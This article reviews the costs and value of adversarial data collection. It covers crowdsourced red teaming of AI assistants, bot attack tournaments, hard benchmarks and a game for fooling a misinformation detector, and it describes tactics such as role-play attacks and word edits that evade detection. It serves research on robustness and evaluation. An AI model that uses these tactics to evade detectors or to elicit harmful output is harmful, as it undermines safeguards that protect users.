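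By the contestants' own count, the platform wrongly credited the model with ten of its 53 recorded wins. Only two of the contestants' 47 recorded wins were false, both because they had highlighted the wrong answer. A scoring rule that counted the missed wins could have cut the solo time per success by about a fifth, to just under 21 minutes. However, the contestants judged their own questions and had an interest in finding missed wins.

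They also listed the tactics that had worked for them:

- asking for a complete answer, such as the "full location" of a television plot, because the model preferred short ones
- changing the register, for instance by asking as a five-year-old would
- asking something that requires the whole paragraph
- relying on common sense about causes and effects
- asking about a person or thing that the passage mentions several times

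Questions that asked for both "what" and "why" often fooled the model, as did those whose answers drew on separate parts of the passage. The model handled synonyms well, along with questions about names and dates, even when the paragraph contained several other names. But the winning team had fooled it with nearly matching dates. A list of tactics from one small group therefore only provides ideas to test, and nobody in this contest measured how often each tactic worked.

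Some tactics also produced questions that no ordinary reader would ask. One, about the television heroine Buffy, begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". Romero Diaz and colleagues blamed this partly on the format, which accepted only answers that appear word for word in the passage. They suggested platforms also score how natural a question sounds. If a team counts only natural questions as usable, the price per usable question rises again, and none of the published figures include that increase.

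### Conversations and disagreeing judges

Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults. Its standard for success is looser than that for reading questions, which tend to have an agreed answer. Ganguli and colleagues asked workers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and get it to produce offensive or harmful text. At every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to catch a failure.

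At the Mechanical Turk rate, each conversation cost $1.50 to $1.90, so the 38,961 in the dataset would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000, excluding fees and later reviewers' wages. The workers rated about 35 per cent of their attacks as successful, so each success cost between $4.30 and $5.40.

It is hard to know how much weight to give such a success. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, and the researchers measured agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker using Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point rating scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Paying more reviewers would make the average rating steadier, but would not settle what should count as harm.

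Whether larger assistants were harder to attack depends on the measure. The researchers tested assistants of three sizes, and the workers' own ratings showed no clear difference between them. Scores from an automatic harmfulness model showed larger assistants to be harder to attack, but only among those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies people prefer. Safety training seems to have mattered more than size, although the automatic scorer also supplied the reward in that training, so it was not an independent measure.

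The nearly 39,000 attacks included a good deal of repetition. About 50 of the workers produced some 80 per cent of them. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a given group beginning with a given letter, changing only the group and the letter. Payment per task encourages such repetition. In their own informal tests, the researchers found a type of attack missing from the paid collection, in which the user asks the assistant to play a malevolent character. Ganguli and colleagues called fully manual red teaming "expensive (and possibly slow)" and planned to compare it with automated methods.

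*Adversarial Arena* used bots instead of people to write the conversations. Each of its four tournaments paired every attacking bot with every defending bot, for 25 pairings of 200 conversations each. The tournaments and 13 practice runs produced more than 96,000 conversations, and a run usually finished in under ten hours. The organisers labelled only the roughly 20,000 conversations from the tournaments, of which 19,683 were complete.

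Labelling began with an automatic code analyser. If it found a vulnerability in the assistant's code, the attacker won without a human check. Otherwise, three people from a pool of 30 with security experience voted on whether the assistant had complied with a malicious request. Goyal and colleagues report that, in the 3,900 conversations for which they give votes, the majority counted 593 as successful attacks, but all three voters agreed on only 224. Requiring a unanimous vote would have removed more than 60 per cent of the successes decided by human vote.

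To discourage repetition, the organisers multiplied each attacker's success rate by a score for the variety of wording in its successful attacks. Attackers still drifted towards vulnerable code, which was easier to elicit than openly malicious code or advice. Attackers who did well in one tournament also revealed their best ideas, and defenders were ready for them in the next. The organisers worried that counting only the final tournament would tempt teams to withhold their strongest attacks until then, even though those were the examples the sponsor wanted.

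Amazon's first competition cost far more than crowdwork. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported $250,000 in sponsorship for each of the ten teams, in addition to computing credits, with another $250,000 for winners and $100,000 for runners-up. If the attacking and defending sides each had a winner and a runner-up, the cash came to $3.2 million, or about $163 per labelled conversation. That is a poor estimate of what the data cost, since the money also paid for months of student research and for the assistants under attack. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* offered up to ten teams the same sponsorship for a second competition, from December 2025 to October 2026, with $700,000 in prizes.

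### Prizes for experts, and the checking that followed

*Humanity's Last Exam* offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. At least 1,950 of the 2,500 public questions won no money.

Contributors from more than 500 institutions made over 70,000 attempts to write questions that models would get wrong. Every model the organisers tried had to fail a question that required an exact answer, but one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since it might have guessed. About 13,000 questions passed and went to reviewers with graduate degrees. The public exam contains roughly one question for every 28 attempts, though others went into a private test set of unstated size.

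The prize fund works out to $200 per public question. Each of the 13,000 very difficult questions received one to three reviews in the first round. At the three to five minutes per review given in the instructions, that round would have taken between 650 and 3,250 hours. Phan and colleagues told reviewers that they did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

Before release, experts audited two samples of 200 questions and still found doubtful ones. The original writers could reply, and the organisers revised or removed doubtful questions between the two audits. They estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4 per cent. In biology, chemistry and health it was about 18 per cent, or 25 per cent if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. After release, the organisers also invited the public to report errors.

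Zhai and colleagues later rechecked the questions far more strictly and accepted only 668 unchanged. To accept a question, reviewers had to find no fault in its wording or answer and no serious risk of ambiguity. When a faulty question looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and a third group made the final decision. A question the experts could not settle may still be correct.

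The $500,000 therefore works out at $200 per question if one counts all of them, $236 if one leaves out the 15.4 per cent in dispute, and $749 if one accepts only the 668. Adding the 1,143 repaired questions to the 668 lowers the last figure to $276, excluding the cost of repairs, which Zhai and colleagues do not give. When questions are this difficult, a project can save money by checking them less at the start, but it or someone else may have to pay for more checking later.

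### How long the examples stay useful

Scores on the exam have risen quickly. Just before its release in January 2025, no model the organisers tested scored above 13.4 per cent. By August 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis listed a top score of 55.5 per cent, for Claude Fable 5. An example that cost hundreds of dollars may therefore distinguish between the best models for only a couple of years.

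Questions can remain useful for training after they stop being a hard test. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on different sets of 10,000 questions and tested it on questions that people had written to defeat it. RoBERTa's F1 score was 22.1 after training on ordinary questions and 41.0 after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself. Training on questions written against the much weaker BiDAF gave 39.9, about 94 per cent of that gain. The BiDAF questions were quicker to write and did less damage to RoBERTa's performance on ordinary questions, where it scored 80.0 after training on the BiDAF set and 72.1 after training on the RoBERTa set.

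A team that wants training data might therefore save money by having its writers attack an older model. But when the researchers added the full SQuAD training set, the questions written against RoBERTa gave the better result, 45.9 compared with 42.4. BiDAF learned almost nothing when trained on any of the adversarial sets alone. All three models date from before 2020, so the experiment cannot show whether questions that defeated BiDAF would help train a 2026 model.

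The BiDAF questions stopped being useful as a test within a generation of models. BiDAF itself had scored 5.5 on them, but RoBERTa, after training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, scored 74.1, close to a single human validator's 78.5.

Part of the loss occurred even without a better model. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The new copy answered 19.7 per cent of the validation questions exactly right, although the original had missed every one. For RoBERTa the figure was 15.7 per cent. Some of the writers' effort had gone into exploiting the quirks of one training run, and the researchers suggested targeting several models to make this less likely.

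## Controlled comparisons of adversarial and ordinary data

Those records show what adversarial examples cost, but not whether ordinary ones would have worked as well for less money. Kiela and colleagues quote rough prices of $0.50 and $0.64 per validated example for two ordinary inference datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, and close to $1.00 for *Adversarial NLI*. They add that replacing some ordinary training data with an equal amount from *Adversarial NLI* improves a model, especially when training data are scarce. But the datasets differ in their writers and source texts as well as in whether a model was in the loop, and Nie and colleagues thought their own writers had better incentives to do good work. A fair comparison requires assigning writers to the two methods at random.

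### One round on 10,000 passages

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, compared adversarial and ordinary data collection using 741 question writers. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a model of similar strength, and the third wrote questions without a model to fool. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and the two adversarial groups earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model. The project cost about $50,000 and took seven months, including pilots.

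The researchers then built three matched training sets of about 11,300 questions each. For each passage, they put the questions that had fooled BERT into the first set, an equal number chosen at random from the same group's five questions into the second, and an equal number chosen at random from the ordinary group's questions into the third. They did the same for ELECTRA, then trained three types of model on each set ten times. The table gives RoBERTa's average exact-match scores (the percentage of answers identical to the reference) after training on the three BERT sets.

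| Test | Ordinary questions | Random questions from the BERT group | Only questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI*, written against RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| DROP, also written against a model | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| Natural Questions | 47.9 | 48.1 | 41.6 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

Training on adversarial data improved results on tests that people had written to fool a model, but usually hurt results on other tests. BERT models trained on ordinary questions scored significantly higher than those trained on adversarial questions on nine of 12 outside datasets. On six, the gap was more than ten points, even though the people who wrote the ordinary questions could not earn a bonus.

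Questions that fooled the model were often worse training data than a random sample that included failed attempts. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Wrong labels may also have contributed, because validators checked only about a fifth of the questions. Mislabeled questions are concentrated among the apparent successes, since a model that answers one correctly is recorded as fooled.

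The matched sets contain about 13,600 questions that fooled BERT and 17,500 that fooled ELECTRA, out of roughly 50,000 from each group. At 15 cents a question plus the bonus, each question that fooled the model therefore cost about 58 to 70 cents before the cost of checking, four or five times as much as an ordinary question. A question picked at random from either adversarial group cost only about 20 cents. A team that discards the questions that failed to fool the model may be paying several times more for worse training data.

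Writers working against BERT also asked fewer "when" questions, probably because it was good at dates. Of the 1,130 development questions in each BERT set, 148 began with "when" in the ordinary set, 103 in the random adversarial set and 50 in the set that fooled the model. Random assignment makes it fairly safe to attribute this shift to the model in the loop, although nobody tested whether the shift caused the lower scores. Kaushik and colleagues suggested giving writers existing questions to edit, which might keep the mix of questions closer to that in ordinary data.

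Adding ordinary questions to the adversarial training data removed most of the harm, but only if the adversarial data included questions that had failed to fool the model. The researchers added the 23,100 ordinary questions on which they had trained the original target models. RoBERTa then scored 46.7 on TriviaQA with the random adversarial questions and 48.0 with the new ordinary ones, but only 38.8 with just the adversarial questions that had fooled the model. On the *Beat the AI* questions written against RoBERTa, it still scored higher with the random adversarial questions than with the new ordinary ones, 24.6 to 16.1.

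### Twenty rounds on ten passages

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that the benefits of adversarial data would take more rounds to appear. To make many rounds affordable, they used only ten paragraphs from old books. Three groups of crowdworkers each wrote 20 rounds of 550 sentences that a paragraph either did or did not entail. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and the third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far.

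Other workers checked every sentence. The researchers kept a sentence if the first three checkers all agreed on its label or, when they disagreed, if four out of five did, whether or not the sentence had fooled the model. They discarded about 30 per cent of the ordinary sentences and 37 per cent of those written against the changing model. For the test, eight specialists wrote 1,000 new sentences about the same ten paragraphs without a model in the loop, and 979 passed a check by crowdworkers.

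The model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate for the first four rounds. Its accuracy then levelled off, and the models trained on adversarial data overtook it. By round 20, the model trained on sentences written against the changing target scored 84.4 per cent. It made 26 per cent fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences, which therefore scored about 79 per cent. The model trained on sentences written against the fixed target scored between the two. People scored 93.2 per cent.

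An adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because it took longer to write and check. Wallace and colleagues still thought adversarial sentences were better value in the long run, because more ordinary sentences brought little benefit.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the sentences themselves. Sentences written against the changing model were longer, more varied in wording and less like one another, and their syntax grew more complex over the rounds. They also contained fewer accidental clues to the label. A model that saw only the sentence, without the paragraph, predicted the label correctly 75.4 per cent of the time for ordinary data and 69.7 per cent for the changing-model data. But the fixed-model data contained just as few clues (69.3 per cent) and still trained a weaker model, so something else must have helped. The researchers did not vary these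 properties one at a time, so any of them could be a side effect rather than a cause.

Part of the gain was also specific to the target model. A different model, ALBERT, reached 85.8 per cent accuracy when trained on the sentences written against the changing RoBERTa and 83.1 per cent when trained on the ordinary ones, which is about 16 per cent fewer errors instead of 26.

### How far the two studies disagree

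Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from how they tested their models. Wallace and colleagues tested theirs on the same paragraphs they had used for training. On inference tests about other texts, training on any of the three datasets barely changed the model's performance. So neither study found that adversarial data generally helps with ordinary material from elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues found harm where Wallace and colleagues found no effect, probably because Wallace's models had already learned the task from three large existing datasets.

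The studies also differed in how many examples they collected per passage. The BERT sets in the question-answering study had about three questions per passage, while the inference study ended with about 700 sentences per paragraph. The question-answering study had more examples in total, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference in their results. A more likely reason is that ordinary writers still have plenty of obvious things to write after three examples but not after several hundred. At that point, writers who work against a model that already handles the obvious examples would have more reason to look further.

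Retraining the target between rounds seems less important. The group that faced an unchanging model, as Kaushik's writers did, also beat the ordinary group in the end. More thorough checking may have helped too, since it would have removed many false wins.

The 26 per cent is worth discounting a little because the specialists who wrote the test loosely followed categories from an earlier analysis of *Adversarial NLI*, and so may have favoured the kinds of difficulty that adversarial writers look for. A second test, pooled from all three groups' sentences, showed the same trend, but two of those groups had been writing against a model.

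In these comparisons, adversarial data has a real advantage only on a narrow subject, after ordinary writers have supplied the easy examples. It is unclear whether enough rounds would produce the same advantage on a broad subject. Matching the inference study's coverage on 10,000 passages would take about seven million checked examples, although a model might well learn enough from far fewer. All the models in both studies date from 2020 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated either study with current models.

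### A test made of one model's mistakes

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a test built from one model's failures gives higher scores to later models that differ from that model, even if they are no better.

Suppose three models answer the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 100 wrong, and a team turns those 100 into a test. Model B also gets 100 wrong but shares only 50 of these with A, so it scores 50 per cent on the test. Model C gets 80 wrong and shares 60 of them with A, so it scores 40 per cent. C is the best of the three, but it ranks below B on the test because the test leaves out 50 of B's mistakes and only 20 of C's.

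Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, extended the argument to people. Careful readers disagree about some items, so a test built only from items on which one such reader disagrees with the majority would give that reader a score of zero. Bowman concluded that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability. Researchers had nevertheless cited *Adversarial NLI* as evidence that language models ignore negation.

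In filtering experiments with 18 models, Phang and colleagues found that nearly every model fell in the ranking, typically by several places, when the filter used that same pretrained model, and none rose. They have less evidence on human-written attacks, for which only two of the 18 models had served as targets. On the last two rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, the target, RoBERTa, scored well below the one in three expected from guessing, most other models scored about one in three, and only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better. Stronger models still tended to do better on the human-written tests. Human attacks may therefore distort rankings less than filtering does, but neither target was among the strongest models, and filtering had distorted rankings most when it used those.

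Kiela and colleagues concede that they cannot account for models that do not exist yet. They propose using several different target models, which relies on these failing in roughly the same places as future ones. They also argue that the worst case matters more than the average one for systems that people rely on, and that using new tests each round is no stranger than holding yearly translation contests, whose scores nobody compares across years.

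The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Bowman and Dahl accept contests that compare systems by how hard it is to collect valid attacks against each one, and Bowman endorsed live head-to-head comparisons in the keynote at *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection*. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether to keep the examples afterwards as a fixed test.

### Panels, relatives and ageing tests

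Newer measurements partly support relying on several models. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied benchmarks whose builders drop the questions that enough models on a panel answer correctly. One model's answer decides whether a question stays only when the rest of the panel is one correct answer short of the number needed to drop it. The builders then keep the question if the model fails and drop it if the model succeeds. A model's own answers can therefore lower its score on the finished benchmark but never raise it.

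Li measured the penalty using randomly drawn panels and stored answers to BigCodeBench, a programming test. Serving on an eight-model panel lowered a model's score by about 4.1 points, and serving on a 96-model panel lowered it by about 0.4. Roughly a third of the penalty remained when Li scored the models on answers to a different prompt format, which had not been used in the vote. When four of the eight panel models came from one family, that family's other models scored about 0.7 points lower, even though they had not voted.

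MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a widely used knowledge test, shows the effect in a released benchmark. Its builders removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, and four of the eight belonged to the Llama 2 line. On the original questions that survived, Li found 36 pairs of models whose order had clearly reversed, and in every pair the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2. Among the 35 models that were not Llama 2 descendants and did not score close to chance, no more pairs changed places than in random subsets of the questions. The builders also removed questions by hand, so filtering with the eight models may not explain all of the reversals. Still, the filtering seems to be unfair mainly to models related to those eight, which a buyer can check for.

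*Humanity's Last Exam* accepted an exact-answer question only if every model tested got it wrong. Phan and colleagues tested questions without pictures on six models, four of them from OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview). The rule guaranteed that the tested models would have low scores at release, and it may have slightly lowered the scores of closely related models.

Wrong answer keys distort such tests further. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions. The reference answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible, so a model that reasoned perfectly would lose marks on all 16. The researchers also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer, such as a metal fatigue problem whose answer depends on which of two standard values the solver assumes.

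A fixed test also ages, and Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a score for how adversarial it still is. They borrow a model from educational testing, in which someone with skill β answers a question of difficulty θ correctly with probability σ(γ(β − θ)). The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, and γ measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. For each question, the score is:

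μ(1 + κ)/(1 + δ)

Here μ is a skilled person's probability of answering correctly minus a skilled model's. κ increases with how well the question separates test-takers, and δ increases with disagreement among expert humans, which may mean the question is ambiguous. A test's score is the average over its questions. If the score is negative, models do better than people and the test is no longer adversarial.

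Sung and colleagues applied the score to four datasets, using ten models up to GPT-4 and Llama 3. The Quizbowl questions from 2018 had been the most adversarial set against the models of 2020, but their score fell steeply to 0.13 by 2024. Two others, a set of two-step general-knowledge questions and a set of claims from a fact-checking game, had negative scores by 2022. The team's new dataset scored highest, at 0.31, and declined least, but the team had used the score to reward its writers, which biased the comparison in its favour. Models have improved so much since then that all four figures are out of date. Updating them takes little new human labour, since researchers can reuse the existing human answers with new models.

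### What to buy

An adversarial example is worth buying for training if it replaces more ordinary examples than the same money would buy. Kaushik's results show that on a broad task with few examples per passage, it replaces less than one for most ordinary uses, so adversarial examples are a poor buy even at the same price. A team that expects people to attack its system has better reason to buy them, and it should keep the failed attempts and mix in ordinary data. On a narrow task where more ordinary data no longer helps, an adversarial example that costs as much as two ordinary ones can easily be worth more than both. A cautious team could start with ordinary data and switch to adversarial collection when accuracy levels off.

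Difficult test items are valuable because they reveal differences in accuracy with fewer questions. Bowman and Dahl say that a few thousand items are enough to tell 80 per cent accuracy from 81, and that telling 98 from 98.1, the same relative cut in errors, takes about 100 times as many. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives a factor of only about 12, because scores near 100 per cent vary less. On that estimate, a test hard enough to lower scores from 98 to 80 per cent needs about a twelfth as many items to detect the same relative cut in errors.

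That is worth the money at four or five times the ordinary price, which is what Kaushik's writers earned for a win, even with thorough checking added. It is not worth it at the rate in the 2021 writing-assistant study, where a usable example took unassisted writers about 85 times as long as an ordinary question. Any saving is only useful if the buyer doesn't need to compare the target models or, preferably, their close relatives.

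## A case study: from players' edits to the design of a generator

A team that can't afford thousands of human attacks might collect a few dozen, work out how people made them, and have a program generate the rest. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2022) took the first steps towards this in *A Game for Crowdsourcing Adversarial Examples for False Information Detection*. They argued that human attacks take too much time and money, while automatic ones often change a text's meaning. They wanted to find out which edits fool a false-information detector without changing the claim, so that a later generator could copy them.

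### How the game worked

The player sees a tweet that makes a false claim and that the detector has correctly labelled false. The player then tries to make the detector fairly confident that the tweet is true by rewording it without changing the claim.

Suppose that the tweet reads "New York will ban umbrellas for 48 hours from Monday" and the detector puts the chance that it is true at 6 per cent. The player changes "48 hours" to "2 days", and the figure rises to 15 per cent. Changing "New York" to "NYC" raises it to 40, and changing "ban" to "bans" lowers it to 35, so the player undoes that edit and tries something else. In most versions of the game, the player wins at 70 per cent. (The tweet and the figures are invented.)

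When a player asked for a hint, the game deducted a point and highlighted the word whose removal would change the detector's score the most. Some challenges limited the number of tries, set a lower target or banned hints. A leaderboard showed the top five players.

To prevent cheating, the software limited how far an edited tweet could stray from the original. It counted the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, and rejected the edit if the count exceeded 70 per cent of the original's length. This stopped players from writing an entirely new tweet but not from changing the meaning, since adding "not" takes only four characters, including the space. The researchers therefore checked the results by hand.

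The detector was a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, which labelled each tweet by its words and gave more weight to rare ones. The researchers trained it on 10,700 tweets about Covid-19, a subject they chose because their Slovak players would know it. They removed tweets that were short, ambiguous or mostly names, which left 41 for the game.

Seventeen people with a background in IT played for a total of about 17 hours over two weeks. They produced 130 edited tweets, including failed attempts. The researchers discarded two that changed the original information and three that players skipped immediately. Of the remaining 125, 80 (64 per cent) fooled the detector.

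That is about 13 minutes of play per success, including failed attempts. The three specialists in the 2022 question-answering contest took twice as long when they worked alone, but they faced a different task and a stronger type of model. At 13 minutes each, a training set of 10,000 successful attacks would take more than 2,100 hours of play, plus the time to check them.

### Seven kinds of edit

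The players made 1,905 basic edits, of which 1,530 replaced a word and the rest were split almost evenly between additions and deletions. About two-thirds of all the edits raised the detector's confidence that the tweet was true. From these edits, Cegin and colleagues identified seven recurring strategies. In the table, the singular/plural example is invented and the others come from the paper.

| Strategy | Example | Uses | Uses in successful attempts | Share in successful attempts |
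|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a name | "coronavirus" to "covid19" | 112 | 77 | 69% |
| Abbreviating or expanding | "72 hours" to "72h" | 90 | 58 | 64% |
| Changing a phrase | "Cure for Corona Virus" to "Treatment for #covid19" | 71 | 58 | 82% |
| Changing a spelling | "apperaing" to "appearing" | 48 | 37 | 77% |
| Changing the tense | "compares" to "is comparing" | 47 | 33 | 70% |
| Switching singular and plural | "salad" to "salads" | 29 | 24 | 83% |
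| Changing units | "48 hours" to "2 days" | 24 | 19 | 79% |
| All strategies | | 421 | 306 | 73% |

The appropriate baseline for each strategy's success rate is 73 per cent, the share of all strategy uses that occurred in successful attempts, not the 64 per cent of attempts that succeeded. The share of uses is higher because successful attempts contained more of them, 3.8 on average compared with 2.6 in failed ones.

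Players replaced names more often than they made any other kind of edit, but the share of these replacements that came in successful attempts was slightly below average. Among the common strategies, phrase changes had the highest share. Switching between singular and plural had a marginally higher share, but players used it only 29 times, and just three more of those uses came in successful attempts than the average would predict.

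These figures are too weak to justify designing a generator that changes phrases first and replaces names less often. By a standard chi-squared test, differences this large would occur about 15 per cent of the time even if all seven strategies were equally likely to appear in successful attempts. The test also assumes that the 421 uses were independent, but they were not, because a few people made them on the same 41 tweets, often several in one attempt.

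More data of the same kind would not show whether a strategy causes wins either. A player can change units only in a tweet that contains a measurement, and such tweets may be easier to disguise for other reasons. Someone who keeps going for half an hour will probably try more strategies and is also more likely to win, which makes the less obvious strategies look effective. Every strategy in a winning attempt also gets equal credit, even if one edit alone caused the win and another lowered the score. To measure a strategy's effect, the researchers could have applied it by itself to every tweet where it fitted and recorded how the detector's confidence changed. They would have needed someone to make the edits, but no new players.

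The phrase-change example raises another problem, because the edit makes the tweet less false. Claiming a treatment is weaker than claiming a cure, and more likely to be true. If players won by toning down claims in this way, some of those wins broke the rules, and the detector may have been right to change its answer. The researchers removed only two tweets for changing the information when they checked by hand, but they don't mention any independent validators. If stricter validators had rejected a quarter of the 80 successes, the time per usable example would have risen from 13 to 17 minutes.

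### How good players differed from poor ones

Cegin and colleagues found that the most successful players used all seven strategies at some point, while weaker players often relied on one or two, usually phrase changes and abbreviations. This is a little surprising for phrase changes, which made up 19 per cent of strategy uses in successful attempts and only 11 per cent in failed ones.

The best players also learned from one tweet to the next. For example, they noticed that replacing "coronavirus" or "covid-19" with "covid19" usually raised the score a lot. A detector that works from individual words treats these as unrelated terms, and "covid19" was presumably more common in the true tweets it had learned from. But players who only repeated old tricks ran out of things to change and gave up. The better ones tried small edits, watched the score, and when an edit worked, made the same kind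 of edit elsewhere in the tweet.

Hints could mislead players. Weaker players tended to change only the highlighted word, then the next one, and found it increasingly hard to make progress, while stronger players more often rewrote the surrounding words.

Patience also seemed to matter, since successful attempts lasted an average of 9 minutes 46 seconds, compared with just over 3 minutes for failed ones. Part of this difference arises because giving up early produces a short failed attempt, and nobody knows how many of those attempts would have succeeded with another ten minutes. Players rated their successful challenges 4.21 out of 5 for enjoyment and their unsuccessful ones 2.43, so a harder detector might drive away players the project would need to keep.

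These findings come from observing 17 players. Someone who plays more has more chances to use every strategy and to get better at the game, so using a variety of strategies could be a result of experience rather than a reason for success.

### One expert against two more detectors

To see whether the strategies would work on more complex detectors, the researchers asked one of their best players to attack two neural networks trained on the same collection of Covid tweets. One was DistilBERT, a small transformer language model, and the other was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. The table gives the expert's results, with the original detector for comparison. The times and numbers of tries are averages for successful challenges.

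| Detector | Successes | Time | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | Not given separately | 3 min 4 s | 10 |
| DistilBERT | 18 of 25 (72%) | 3 min 55 s | 16 |
| LSTM | 23 of 29 (79%) | 1 min 25 s | 7 |

Against DistilBERT, the expert failed seven times in a row and then succeeded 18 times in a row. This detector was initially far more certain that the tweets were false, giving them an average chance of 0.096 per cent of being true, compared with 6.35 per cent from the original detector. Most edits changed a tweet's chance by less than 0.001 per cent, until a final edit raised it by more than 70 per cent. The expert learned to use the tiny changes as clues.

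A skilled person who knew the seven strategies could fool all three detectors, but the results don't show that the strategies were the reason, because nobody attacked the new detectors without knowing them. The expert had read the analysis, was already good at the game and was working with the same 41 tweets. The expert also attacked the LSTM last, so practice alone might explain why it took the least time. Cegin and colleagues acknowledge that the order may have mattered.

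A simpler test would have been to run the 80 original successes through the two new detectors, but the paper gives no figures for this. If most had worked unchanged, a team could reuse old attacks instead of paying for new ones.

A program can change units, abbreviations and plurals with fairly simple rules, but replacing a name requires a list of alternative names, and rewriting a phrase requires something close to a full paraphraser. These two harder strategies made up 43 per cent of uses in the main study, but 55 per cent in the expert's successes against DistilBERT and 58 per cent against the LSTM. The rules that are easiest to program may therefore cover less of what people do when they attack a better detector, although one player's habits are weak evidence for this.

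### The generator they proposed

The paper ends with a design for a generator based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program, called the agent, would edit a tweet one step at a time and see how the detector responded, much as a player does. The design has three main parts:

- **Actions.** In one version, the agent picks each next word from the K words that a language model considers most likely. In the other, it chooses one of the seven strategies and applies it.
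- **State.** This is the agent's description of the current tweet, compressed into a list of numbers by a neural network called an autoencoder, together with information about the possible next actions.
- **Reward.** One part depends on the detector's confidence that the tweet is true. The other depends on how closely the tweet matches the original, according to several automatic text-comparison scores.

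For training, Cegin and colleagues favoured deep Q-learning. The agent estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and after each step it adjusts the estimate towards:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in that state. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. In deep Q-learning, a neural network makes these estimates, because there are too many possible tweets to list. An edit that earns no immediate reward can still have a high value if it makes a later edit more effective, so the agent could learn something like patience. Occasional random actions would make it explore, as the better players did.

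The researchers planned to compare the two sets of actions, which would test whether studying human attacks was useful. If an agent that chose words freely did as well as one that used the seven strategies, analysing the players would have been a waste of time.

The researchers also planned to use the recorded games directly, through inverse reinforcement learning. The program infers a reward that would explain what the players did, rather than being given one, and then trains on it. This might pick up preferences they had missed. But it would have only 125 games to learn from, and some of the players' choices reflected boredom, hints and the points system rather than good judgement.

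The weakest part of the design is probably its measure of meaning. The scores the paper mentions, BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE, mostly count matching words. For example, changing "48 hours" to "2 days" in "The museum will close for 48 hours" preserves the meaning but keeps only five of the seven words, for a word-overlap F1 score of 0.71. Inserting "not" before "close" reverses the meaning but keeps all seven words, for an F1 of 0.93. An agent rewarded for overlap could learn to make edits like the second and avoid some of the strategies that the players had found.

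The part of the reward based on confidence could fail too. DistilBERT's raw confidence barely changes until the last edit, so an agent would get almost no guidance before then. Rewarding relative changes would help, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent is tiny in absolute terms but doubles the detector's estimate.

### What the researchers did next

Cegin and the others do not seem to have built the generator. *Ján Čegiň*, Brno University of Technology's list of his publications up to late 2025, includes no paper on one. Other researchers did train XARELLO, a reinforcement-learning attacker for misinformation detectors, described briefly in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024). In *Supervisor's review of the dissertation* (2025), Šimko credits Cegin with investigating whether retraining detectors on examples from the game made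 them stronger, but the 2022 paper contains no retraining experiment.

ChatGPT arrived a few months after the game paper, and Cegin began studying whether language models could replace crowdworkers altogether. *Ján Čegiň has successfully defended his thesis on LLM-based data augmentation*, an announcement from KInIT, the Slovak research institute where he works, describes the change of direction. The new work was about producing ordinary training examples, with no target model to fool, so its costs help estimate the price of a generated attempt but not of a successful attack.

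In *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (2023), Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky repeated a 2020 study in which crowdworkers had reworded requests, such as a question about when a bank opens, but gave the same sentences and similar instructions to ChatGPT. One of the researchers read every ChatGPT paraphrase and found that all kept the meaning, though about 5 per cent were oddly formal. One of the formal ones was "At what moment do the bank employees arrive to commence their workday?" ChatGPT's paraphrases contained 1,218 different words, compared with 946 in the crowdworkers' set.

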